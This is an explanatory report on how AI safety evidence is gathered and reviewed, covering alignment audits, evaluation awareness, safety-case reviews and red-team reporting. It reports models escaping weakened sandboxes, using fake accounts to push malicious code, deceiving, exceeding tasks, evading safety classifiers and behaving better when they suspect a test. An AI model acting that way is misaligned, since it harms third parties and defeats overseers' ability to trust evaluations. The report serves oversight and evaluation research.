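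Four teams then investigated the model. Three had access to its training data and its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and found the hidden objective. The fourth had only an ordinary customer's access and did not find it. Four teams are too few to give a reliable detection rate, but the result suggests that auditors who can only converse with a model may miss a flaw that auditors with more access would find.

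AI auditors did less well on the same model. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a single AI investigator identified the objective in 13 per cent of its attempts, rising to 42 per cent when another agent combined the findings of many investigations. A different kind of agent, which held many short and varied conversations, found seven of ten behaviours that the researchers had planted in test models.

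Simply running more investigators would not solve the problem. If ten attempts were independent and each had a 13 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 75 per cent of the time. The developer would then have up to ten different explanations and would need a way to recognize the right one.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a larger test set, *AuditBench*, from 56 models in which they had planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. The models did not disclose these behaviours when asked directly. Investigation tools that worked well by themselves did not always help an AI auditor that had to decide when to use them. Models that had learned a behaviour from documents about themselves were much easier to audit than models that had learned it from example conversations.

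Detection rates from trials in which researchers plant flaws in a model are hard to apply to a real model. A flaw that arises by accident in ordinary training may be easier or harder to find than any planted flaw. Auditors in a trial also have reason to expect a flaw, so they may search longer than auditors of a new product. A developer should include some unaltered models in its trials to learn how often its auditors report flaws that are not there.

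### The risk rating of Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes one of the tests behind the decision. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 per cent and the older Mythos 5 in 39 per cent.

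The test concerned a failing that had already affected real people. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which UK AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the public version's safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise's scope in ways that affected real people and organizations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

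After this and other incidents, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task as two faults in the models' alignment. The fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent on the sandbox test is therefore relevant evidence of improvement. The difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is too small to mean much.

However, Anthropic gave a less reassuring overall rating to newer models that left the sandbox much less often. In June, it had corrected the summary of Mythos 5's system card to describe the model's alignment risk as "very low". By September, it rated the risk from Opus 5.5 as "low", citing the August Risk Report. These ratings may still be consistent, because they concern catastrophes and also depend on the models' capabilities. The summer's incidents had also shown how a model could behave outside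 a staged test.

Readers still cannot tell what sandbox rate would have raised the rating to the next level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk is low, but calls Anthropic's assessments of whether a new model has crossed a threshold "a function of vibes". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had also written a brief outside review of the August argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, based on the report alone.

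### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI reached the opposite decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, confirming on 28 September 2026 that it would not release the model in October as planned. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company made this decision because the model showed what it considered high levels of deception and went beyond its assigned tasks without checking back for directions.

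Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that people had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. That would have made the second fault more serious. A model that exceeds its task does limited damage when a person approves each step. A customer who leaves it to work alone for a day may not notice the problem until the end.

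The decision shows that evidence of misconduct can stop a release even when a competitive product is nearly ready. But OpenAI still sets "the bar" itself, and cancelling a release does not remove the risk inside the company. Jain said OpenAI wanted its model development to be safe inside the company as well as after release. Earlier that month, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra had described an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. A model that fails before release may already have been working on the company's systems, so a developer needs evidence from this earlier stage too.

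### How often models recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) put the rate at 1 to 2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 per cent for experimental models trained by reinforcement learning. Some models searched for the file containing the grading program or reasoned about what the grader wanted.

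The UK institute AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a far higher figure for a recent model. In testing, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

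A model may suspect that it is being tested without being convinced of it. If it has the same suspicion in real use, it might behave the same way in both settings. A model that can tell tests from real use poses a greater danger, and developers can measure this ability only if they also record how often the model mistakes real use for a test.

A model may recognise that it is being tested far more often than its written reasoning shows. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. The previous model identified evaluations 72 per cent of the time but disclosed its awareness in 11 per cent of interactions. A developer that looked only at disclosures would have concluded that awareness of evaluations was falling.

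Anthropic therefore also examines the model's internal activity, using a method described in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the investigator has connected the model's awareness of the test to a particular choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

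These scores do not show whether awareness made the choices better or worse. A model might notice a test and behave better, or notice that a task is artificial and put less effort into it. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, so readers do not know how far to discount the good results.

### Why awareness weakens good results most

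Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models like Juniper have a serious hidden flaw, and that an audit finds 42 of them. Of the 958 models that pass, 58 are flawed. A model that passes the audit therefore has about a 6 per cent chance of being flawed, down from 10 per cent before the audit.

Now suppose that most of the flawed models recognize the audit and behave well, so the audit finds only five. Of the 995 models that pass, 95 are flawed, or about 9.5 per cent. Passing the audit is now almost no evidence that a model is free of the flaw. But if people have confirmed that the five failures show real flaws, each failure is as informative as before.

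The same reasoning applies to the rate of misconduct. Imagine a model that suspects a test in 96 per cent of scenarios and behaves perfectly in all of them. If it misbehaved in 3.1 per cent of scenarios overall, it would have misbehaved in more than three quarters of the remaining 4 per cent. The two percentages for Mythos 5.2 come from different tests, and nothing suggests that its behaviour is this extreme. But a low overall rate cannot rule out this pattern, so the developer needs separate evidence about how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test.

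A model's awareness that it is being tested can sometimes make a bad result misleading too, because the model may break a rule in a staged setting where it believes nobody can be hurt. Developers should be slow to dismiss a bad result for this reason, since a model that behaves badly whenever it thinks a situation is unreal can do real harm when it is mistaken. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

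According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and the UK institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested. Either explanation predicts good behavior in a test the model can recognize. To tell which is right, testers need to vary how much the model suspects it is being tested while keeping the temptation to misbehave the same.

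In December 2026, OpenAI also reported that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may give the answers that evaluators expect. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) lists the four checks the company uses: fixed tests, monitoring during training, monitoring during internal use, and AI agents that search for misconduct. Fixed tests are probably the easiest for a model to recognize. Both kinds of monitoring can record what the model does outside staged tests.

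### More realistic tests

One remedy is to remove the signs that a model is being tested. OpenAI's report calls for realistic data and realistic responses from the software the model uses, because inconsistencies can reveal the test. Developers can do this partly by building tests from work that models have already done.

OpenAI used this approach for GPT-6 Astra, simulating more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Tasks from real work are more convincing than invented stories, but few of them offer a strong temptation. If a kind of misconduct occurred once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 54,000 would more likely than not contain no example of it. Testers can add temptations, but each one may look out of place.

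Realism can also be dangerous. Internet access made the UK institute's cyber test more like real work, but it also let Mythos 5 affect people outside the test. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. Testers therefore have to imitate the internet well enough that a model able to investigate its surroundings can't detect the imitation, which becomes harder as models improve.

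### Reading and changing internal activity

If testers cannot hide the test, they can try to suppress the model's awareness of it. They first find a pattern in the model's internal activity that represents the idea of being tested. They then use a technique called steering to weaken that pattern while the model works, and compare the model's behaviour with and without the change.

Hobbhahn reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increases covert harmful behaviour, and that adding awareness reduces it. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between awareness and good conduct, because the researchers changed the awareness themselves. When Anthropic used the same technique to suppress awareness in Claude Mythos Preview, the model behaved slightly worse. In the later Claude Opus 4.7, suppressing awareness increased deception by more than it had in previous models.

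A developer could use the steered result as a more cautious estimate. If Juniper misbehaved in 3 per cent of scenarios normally and in 9 per cent with its awareness suppressed, the safety case should justify using the lower figure. The higher figure may be too pessimistic, because steering can damage other parts of the model's reasoning, including its judgement about right and wrong. Testers can check for this by making an equally large but unrelated change to the model's internal activity. If misconduct rises just as much, the loss of awareness probably did not cause the increase.

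The higher figure could also be too low, because steering may suppress only part of the model's awareness, or the pattern researchers found may represent something slightly different. Yalvaçer writes in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that combining these methods with an open discussion of their limits is perhaps the most innovative part of Anthropic's reporting on Mythos. Outsiders can repeat the work only with access to the model's internals, which Apollo Research (2026) argues external evaluators now need.

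### Evidence from real use

Developers can avoid staging by studying what models do in ordinary work. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Very rarely, it started other agents with permission checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01 per cent of the monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

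This is better evidence about everyday behaviour than a staged audit, but the rate is not comparable with the 3.1 per cent from Mythos 5.2's sandbox test, because most completions give the model no opportunity to misbehave, while the sandbox scenarios were meant to provide one. Even a rate of 0.01 per cent would mean 1,000 cases in ten million completions.

A search of past records can find only what it is designed to detect. Anthropic first looked for incidents in about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which it discovered while preparing material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This larger search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. That is good evidence that Anthropic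 did not miss many similar break-ins, but a search that starts from signs of internet access would not find a model that lied to a colleague or quietly sabotaged research.

Evidence from real use also arrives late. A developer can gather some of it before public release by letting its staff use the model first, but by then the model may have access to the company's code and security systems. When the developer decides whether to allow that internal use, it has only staged tests of the new model and experience with older ones.

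## How an outside reviewer can test the evidence

Most outsiders learn about a developer's tests from a document the developer wrote. Some reviewers also get access to the model, but anyone who reads a system card or safety case can check whether the evidence supports its conclusion.

### Confirming a developer's work or testing its claims

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes outside assessments that confirm a developer's work from those that test its claims by other methods. Assessors can confirm the work by rerunning the developer's tests, examining whether the tests measure the right ability, or following the reasoning from the results to the decision, which the forum calls a holistic review. They can test the claims using methods they choose, such as attacking the safeguards. Developers may also hire outsiders just to add skills or staff to their own testing.

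Suppose Juniper's developer reports that 20 specialists failed to break its safeguards. A reviewer might read the testers' logs and check the grading. The logs and grading could all be correct even if every tester missed an easy attack. A second red team might find that attack, but it would not discover that the company had changed its pass mark after seeing the first results.

Readers need to know what kind of work an outside assessor did. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give little detail about their methods.

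A holistic review requires only documents, so members of the public can attempt one. The forum lists some common errors to look for: treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, citing only favourable results, relying on unchecked assumptions, and being too confident about what attackers cannot do. It also warns that documents describe how safeguards should work, which may differ from how they perform under attack.

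### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety engineers often set out a safety case in a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). A claim is a statement that can be true or false, and evidence is a test result or other record. An argument explains why the evidence, or a group of smaller claims, is a good enough reason to accept the claim. In Juniper's case, the notation might look like this:

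- Claim: a novice would need more than 150 hours to get ten of the 40 requests fulfilled.
- Evidence: 20 specialists each tried for 150 hours, and none of them got ten fulfilled.
- Argument: the specialists were better than novices at evading safeguards and tried at least as hard, so a novice would take at least as long.

The argument linking test evidence to a safety claim needs its own support, such as the testers' past results and a search for working jailbreaks that a novice could copy. Developers often leave this argument out, and readers may fill it in without noticing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* finds this omission even in research on AI safety cases. One framework attached test evidence directly to the claim that a system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack.

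A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim in a safety case, or to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. If someone has published a jailbreak that works on Juniper in an hour, the claim is false. If half the specialists own shares in the company, the claim may still be true, but the evidence for it is weaker. Reviewers go through the case element by element and list the defeaters they find. The developer can then answer each one with more evidence, narrow the claim, or accept the remaining risk and explain why.

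### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, used this method on a case that Google DeepMind had published in 2025. The case concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm in this way:

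1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Tests on proxy tasks showed that the model lacked sufficient stealth or awareness.

If the first step is right, a model that lacks either ability does not pose this threat. DeepMind supported that step by comparing the model with an employee. In its view, ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company.

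Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They praised DeepMind for setting out its argument clearly and publishing its tests, but found these gaps:

- The main claim was too broad. It said that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", while the argument covered only harm through scheming.
- DeepMind did not define severe harm. The reviewers had to choose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident.
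- DeepMind did not specify who would use the model. "Internal deployment" could mean DeepMind alone or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees.
- The tests covered only part of the system. The reviewers drew up a model of the deployed system with 11 components, including memory, software tools, monitors and human reviewers. DeepMind had tested one of them, the language model itself.
- DeepMind asserted that oversight would work but gave little evidence. In its own tests, models swayed human decisions 35 to 56 per cent of the time without detection.
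- DeepMind did not show that the model had tried its best in the tests.

The reviewers also looked for counterexamples to the first step and found two disasters that did not require stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, causing estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million.

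The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike incidents were both accidents, so they do not show how well ordinary controls would stop a deliberate saboteur. Knight Capital's loss was also below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. But CrowdStrike's update shows that one accepted change can do enormous damage, so a model that could make a harmful change look routine might not need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans.

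DeepMind's way of combining the two abilities makes this doubt more serious. For example, a model with stealth but little awareness could still be dangerous if someone put the information it needs into its instructions. The reviewers therefore recommended showing that the model lacks both abilities. They judged that the tests moderately supported narrow claims about the tasks themselves, but only weakly supported the claim that the model lacked these abilities in real use.

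Some of the criticism depends on the purpose of DeepMind's safety case. The reviewers judged it as the basis for a decision to deploy the model, but they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it that way or published it as exploratory research. They also note that safety engineers typically require failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that can cause severe harm. No amount of red teaming could establish a probability that low. This is a good reason to seek other kinds of evidence, but it does not help a reviewer tell a careful red-team exercise from a careless one.

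Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers state which decision the case supports, which version and setting it covers, and what evidence would overturn it. Developers should also explain why they accept the risk from any unresolved defeaters. DeepMind had identified many of the defeaters itself, including the possibility that a model deliberately underperforms, but it did not estimate the risk from them or explain why that risk was acceptable.

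Reviewers should mainly try to show that the system is unsafe, to counter the developer's tendency to look for confirmation that it is safe. They should each read the case alone before discussing it, so that one person's view does not shape everyone else's. In this review, the first separate readings raised many of the doubts that the team later developed, so even a short review can be useful.

### How much a clean result should count

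Barrett and colleagues also asked how much more likely each test result would be if DeepMind's claims were true than if they were false. They did not publish numbers, because they considered the estimates too subjective. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows what a reviewer could calculate if the numbers were available. For n independent trials that all fail to produce harm, the formula is:

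ratio = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n

Here q₁ is the chance that a trial succeeds if the system is dangerous, and q₀ is the chance that it succeeds if the risk is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio close to zero is strong evidence of safety.

Suppose a red team would break weak safeguards 90 per cent of the time and strong ones 10 per cent of the time. Its failure is then nine times as likely with strong safeguards as with weak ones. If the team would break both kinds 90 per cent of the time, or is too weak to break either, its failure is no evidence that the safeguards are strong.

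A fixed list of questions can be much less informative than a skilled team. If a dangerous model gives harmful answers to 0.1 per cent of questions and an acceptable one to 0.05 per cent, a test of 520 questions with no harmful answers is 0.77 times as likely with the dangerous model as with the acceptable one. A developer would need about 4,400 questions with no harmful answers to match the evidence from the skilled team's single failure in the example.

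Kaur's percentages for red teams are illustrative, and developers rarely publish anything that would let a reader estimate the real values. A developer could estimate q₁ by planting weaknesses for the team to find, as it might when checking an AI tester.

Kaur also calculates that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. With a harm rate of 1 per cent and 520 questions, the clean result carries 1.4 times as much information. But the calculation compares harm rates of 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, at which a tester would expect about five and about three failures respectively, so one failure in 520 also favours the lower rate. This does not help a developer who claims that nobody can obtain a particular answer, because one confirmed success in obtaining it disproves the claim.

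### Reporting standards

A reviewer can't do any of this if the developer leaves out the details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities, with 28 criteria developed in consultation with 23 experts. A report should explain, for example, which threat the test concerns, which safeguards were active, how the graders worked and what result would have changed the conclusion. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the paper recommends showing it to an independent body and including a statement from that body in the report.

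*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report. No report met the other seven. For example, none gave a sample question or the full details of how testers had elicited the model's abilities.

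One of their examples shows how an omission can mislead. In OpenAI's report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent on a virology test that asked for one correct answer to each question, so readers could easily have concluded that o3 knew no more virology than o1. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder version that asks for all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent.

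STREAM assesses how well a developer reports a test, so a badly designed test can still earn a high score. The standard also excludes red teaming. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a template for describing an evaluation's context, such as the assessors' resources and any independent review. This template applies more directly to red-team exercises.

Researchers have begun to score documentation automatically. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) used AI agents to assess the documents for 50 models, for less than $3 in total. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80 per cent, while most developers scored below 60. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which also measures completeness, warns of "safetywashing", in which developers present a high documentation score as evidence that their tests were rigorous.

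A company can describe its safety framework completely without fixing any of its faults, so a complete description can be misleading. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that no company earned more than a C+ in the safety index that the Future of Life Institute published in summer 2026. The institute found that companies' frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority for decisions.

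Products built on the models often come with even less information. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that developers had published formal safety documents for only four of 30 leading AI agents.

### Questions for a red-team report

Computer security offers a better precedent for reporting on red teams. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) describes how red teams in that field agree with the organization they attack on goals, a threat model and reporting requirements, and finds less commitment to this practice in AI. A reviewer of an AI red-team exercise can start with the questions below. The failing answers are invented, but each resembles wording a developer might use.

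| Question | Disclosure that would answer it | A failing answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is the threat model? | The attacker's aim, skill, money and time | "We tested against malicious actors." |
| Which safeguards did the testers attack? | Exact versions and dates, and any differences from the product | "We tested a near-final version." |
| How skilled were the testers? | Their past results, and how often they find known weaknesses | "We engaged leading experts." |
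| How long did they work? | Hours for each tester, including those who failed | "Testing took thousands of hours." |
| What access did they have? | The tools and information they had, and which safeguards were off | "Testers had extensive access." |
| What were their incentives? | Pay, bonuses, shares in the company and limits on publication | "The testers were independent." |
| What counted as success? | Sample requests, the pass mark and the grader's error rates | "We found no significant jailbreaks." |
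| What failures did they find? | The number and severity, including partial successes, and the time each took | "We addressed the issues raised." |
| Did anyone retest the repairs? | Who retested them, on which version and with what new attacks | "The reported attacks no longer work." |
| What does the conclusion cover? | The products, customers and internal uses to which it applies | "The model is safe to deploy." |
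| What would void the conclusion? | Specific events or dates that require a new assessment | "We will continue to monitor risks." |

A reviewer should weigh each missing answer against the developer's claim. If a developer claims that attackers would need 150 hours, a report without individual testers' hours cannot support the claim. If the developer reports only that it fixed a serious fault that testers found, the hours matter much less.

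Vague threat models also make it hard to compare companies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that developers should specify which attackers each evaluation represents. System cards may use "expert red teaming" both for a test that represents a lone novice and for one that represents a government laboratory.

Claims about testers' skill also need careful checking. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 10 per cent for its commitment to open-ended red teaming by outsiders. The company's framework mentioned a "strong network" of internal and external red-teamers with deep expertise, but did not commit to a process for finding new kinds of risk or describe the outsiders' methods.

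The testers' instructions belong in the report too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that results can depend on these instructions, who the testers are, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model can use. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts past exercises by how many people took part, their expertise and incentives, how long they worked, and whether they worked in teams. A developer could report all of these details without revealing any of the attacks.

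A red team may also define success as something less than the harm itself. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that red-team exercises usually end when harmful content appears, so they don't show whether a person could use it. To assess a claim about uplift, the reviewer needs further evidence about whether people can use the content.

The question about scope has become more important because companies use their most capable models internally before release. Alan Chan of GovAI said in September 2026 that companies had often not deployed safeguards on these models (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Based on that summer's incidents, Chan thought published evaluations may not have represented how companies used the models. OpenAI had intentionally left safeguards off during the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. A red-team result for the public product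 would not have applied to that test, even if the developer had reported the result well.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that developers publish redacted versions of the confidential reports on internal use that California and New York already require. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* offers a common format for describing the safeguards on internal models and the risk that remains.

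### The questions applied to Claude Fable 5

The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how much a reader can learn by asking these questions. Its section on cyber safeguards covers attacks by several groups. SC Media reported that participants in the public bounty found no universal jailbreak in about 1,000 hours.

From this, a reviewer can see that the testers came from more than one organization and that bounty participants had a financial reason to succeed. Anthropic distinguished narrow jailbreaks from universal ones and disclosed its safeguards' failures as well as their successes. Its automated attacker had succeeded far more often against an older model, which shows that the attacker could break a weaker system.

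The bounty figures support only a modest claim about how much effort it takes to find a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, they are consistent with attackers finding one every 333 hours on average. Ten people working full time would put in that many hours in less than a week.

The total also does not show how long any one person tried, and the number of attempts cannot replace that information. Participants made about 100,000 attempts, averaging one every 36 seconds, so many were probably automated or small variations on earlier ones.

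A reader also cannot tell from these totals how skilled the participants were, what they knew about the safeguards or which kind of attacker they represented. Those details matter most for claims about well-funded groups. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* adds that some of the card's headline results depend on private test methods, large computing budgets or settings that outsiders cannot use. It also found that the card disclosed more about model comparisons, and about test questions that had leaked into the training data, than the OpenAI and Google cards it reviewed.

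Amazon's researchers soon found a narrow jailbreak that the earlier testing had missed, though it did not contradict the finding about universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's published figure for its new classifier covers only the technique Amazon's researchers used, so a reviewer would ask for results against new attacks.

The model that returned on 1 July therefore had different safeguards from the one the bounty participants had attacked. The change probably made it harder to misuse, but the bounty's 1,000 hours did not directly test the new version. They also provide no evidence about Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions.

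The largest gap is that no matching section covers attacks against the biology safeguards. A reviewer could conclude that the cyber safeguards had withstood a moderate amount of public testing, but would have to rely on Anthropic's other publications or ask for the missing results to assess the biology safeguards.

### "Paper safety"

Even complete answers to these questions would describe only tests of a finished product. Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" from other industries without adopting enough of the practice. Researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in fields such as nuclear power and aviation, but engineers in those fields begin a safety case at the start of development and maintain it until they retire the system. If AI developers leave out most of that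 work, the record of those industries is not a reason to trust the developers' safety cases.

Feakins and colleagues describe engineering practices that AI developers could adopt. Engineers keep a log of hazards and assign someone to reduce each one. They first try to remove a hazard from the design, and add protections only if they can't remove it. In the UK, they continue until the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and a named person or organization accepts the risk that remains. To address the risk of biological weapons, an AI developer would start with the training data, then consider how it trains the model to refuse requests, and then add other safeguards. A red-team result would be one piece of evidence near the end of this process.

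Feakins and colleagues warn that without that process, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that people write to approve a decision they have already made. Barrett and colleagues make a similar objection about DeepMind's case, arguing that tests of one version do not show that the company will control later changes or resist commercial pressure to weaken oversight. A model with access to the company's software might also tamper with the tests.

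One reply is that AI developers cannot copy aviation closely. An engineer can choose a part for its known properties, but a developer often learns what a model can do only by testing it after training. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods may not transfer. Their argument still applies to decisions developers control, such as which data to remove and when to stop a training run.

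The criticism is also less accurate for some recent work than for the early proposals. The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues continues after release, and OpenAI's training guidelines of September 2026 extend safety cases into development.

Some AI safety researchers object to safety cases altogether. Feakins and colleagues cite Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and developers should focus on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt's objection applies to paper safety.

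### "Security theater"

Feffer and colleagues argued in 2024 that treating red teaming as a remedy for every possible risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that look protective but do little to improve safety. They criticized how vaguely companies and governments used the term "red teaming", but accepted that the practice could be valuable and that companies might be doing it well in private.

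Developers have shown that red teaming can improve their products. OpenAI fixed two flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day after government testers reported them, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards because of a jailbreak that outsiders found. Some publications now include the hours of work, definitions of success and results of successive bounties, which were mostly missing from the earlier exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined. These details let reviewers argue about how strong the safeguards are, as well as whether anyone tested them.

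*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* finds that many red-teaming campaigns still take place in private and produce only terse summaries, and others have little chance to repeat them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research that questions whether red teaming can produce reliable and reproducible results. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites some analyses that found the quality of public reporting on outside audits has declined.

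A reviewer can check whether a red-teaming exercise could have changed the developer's decision by asking which result would have delayed or stopped the release. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that bad test results can stop a release. But if a developer does not name such a result in advance, outsiders cannot tell whether the exercise could have had that effect. In the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined, no developer specified concrete conditions under which it would have abandoned its conclusions about the model's chemical and biological abilities.

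## Access, independence and legal powers of outside reviewers

A careful reader can find gaps in a developer's published argument, but filling them usually takes material that only the developer has. The developer therefore largely controls how thorough an outside review can be. During 2026, developers, evaluators and governments argued in public about who should get this material and on what terms.

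### What a reviewer needs

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, recommends that assessors receive "only the minimum information necessary", which depends on the task. Someone who checks the developer's reasoning mainly needs documents. Someone who reruns the developer's tests needs a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the marking scheme. A red team needs the same safeguards that users will face, a list of known weaknesses and clear rules about which content the model must withhold.

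Suppose a reviewer wants to check the claim that specialists need more than 150 hours to get ten dangerous requests past Juniper's safeguards.

Without the pre-mitigation model, the reviewer has no baseline for the answers an attacker gets and cannot judge how much help the safeguards block. The forum says a version with limited safety training may help some assessors, and expects them to show that they can keep it secure before they receive it.

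If the company withholds the design of the safeguards, testers may spend most of their time working out what a patient attacker could learn over several months. If they then failed to break the safeguards, that would support a claim only about uninformed attackers. Testers also need to know which safeguards were switched on, or they may credit the classifiers with a refusal that came from the model's training.

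Raw results let a reviewer check the company's count. The reviewer might find in the logs that two of the 20 specialists gave up after ten hours, or that the grader rejected answers an expert would have accepted. Repeating the exercise is a poor substitute, because a different result may be due to chance, but the forum reports that replication often uncovers mistakes in how the original testers set up their tests.

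Reviewers need enough time to confirm a company's claim. A tester who works 40 hours a week needs almost four weeks to spend 150 hours on Juniper. A reviewer with one week could refute the company's claim by breaking the safeguards, but failing to break them in that time would not confirm it. If the review ends after the release, its findings can lead to repairs but cannot stop the release.

Outside reviewers who get a few weeks with a finished model may also get it too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that outsiders have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Tests at that stage could not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. They also cannot show whether the company's monitors cover every internal use of the model, or how its staff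 respond to alerts.

If reviewers cannot publish freely, the reviews a company chooses to release may mislead the public even if they contain nothing false. Suppose a company with weak safeguards commissions five independent reviews and can suppress any of them. If each reviewer has a 30 per cent chance of missing the weakness, the company has an 83 per cent chance of getting at least one favourable review to publish.

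### Who chooses, pays and can silence the reviewer

| Reviewer | Who chooses | Who pays | Who can silence or exclude the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid contractors | The developer | The developer | The developer, through a non-disclosure agreement or by not hiring them again |
| Non-profit evaluators, such as METR | The developer and the evaluator, by agreement | Largely donors, though developers may supply access and computing | The developer, through the terms of publication or by ending access |
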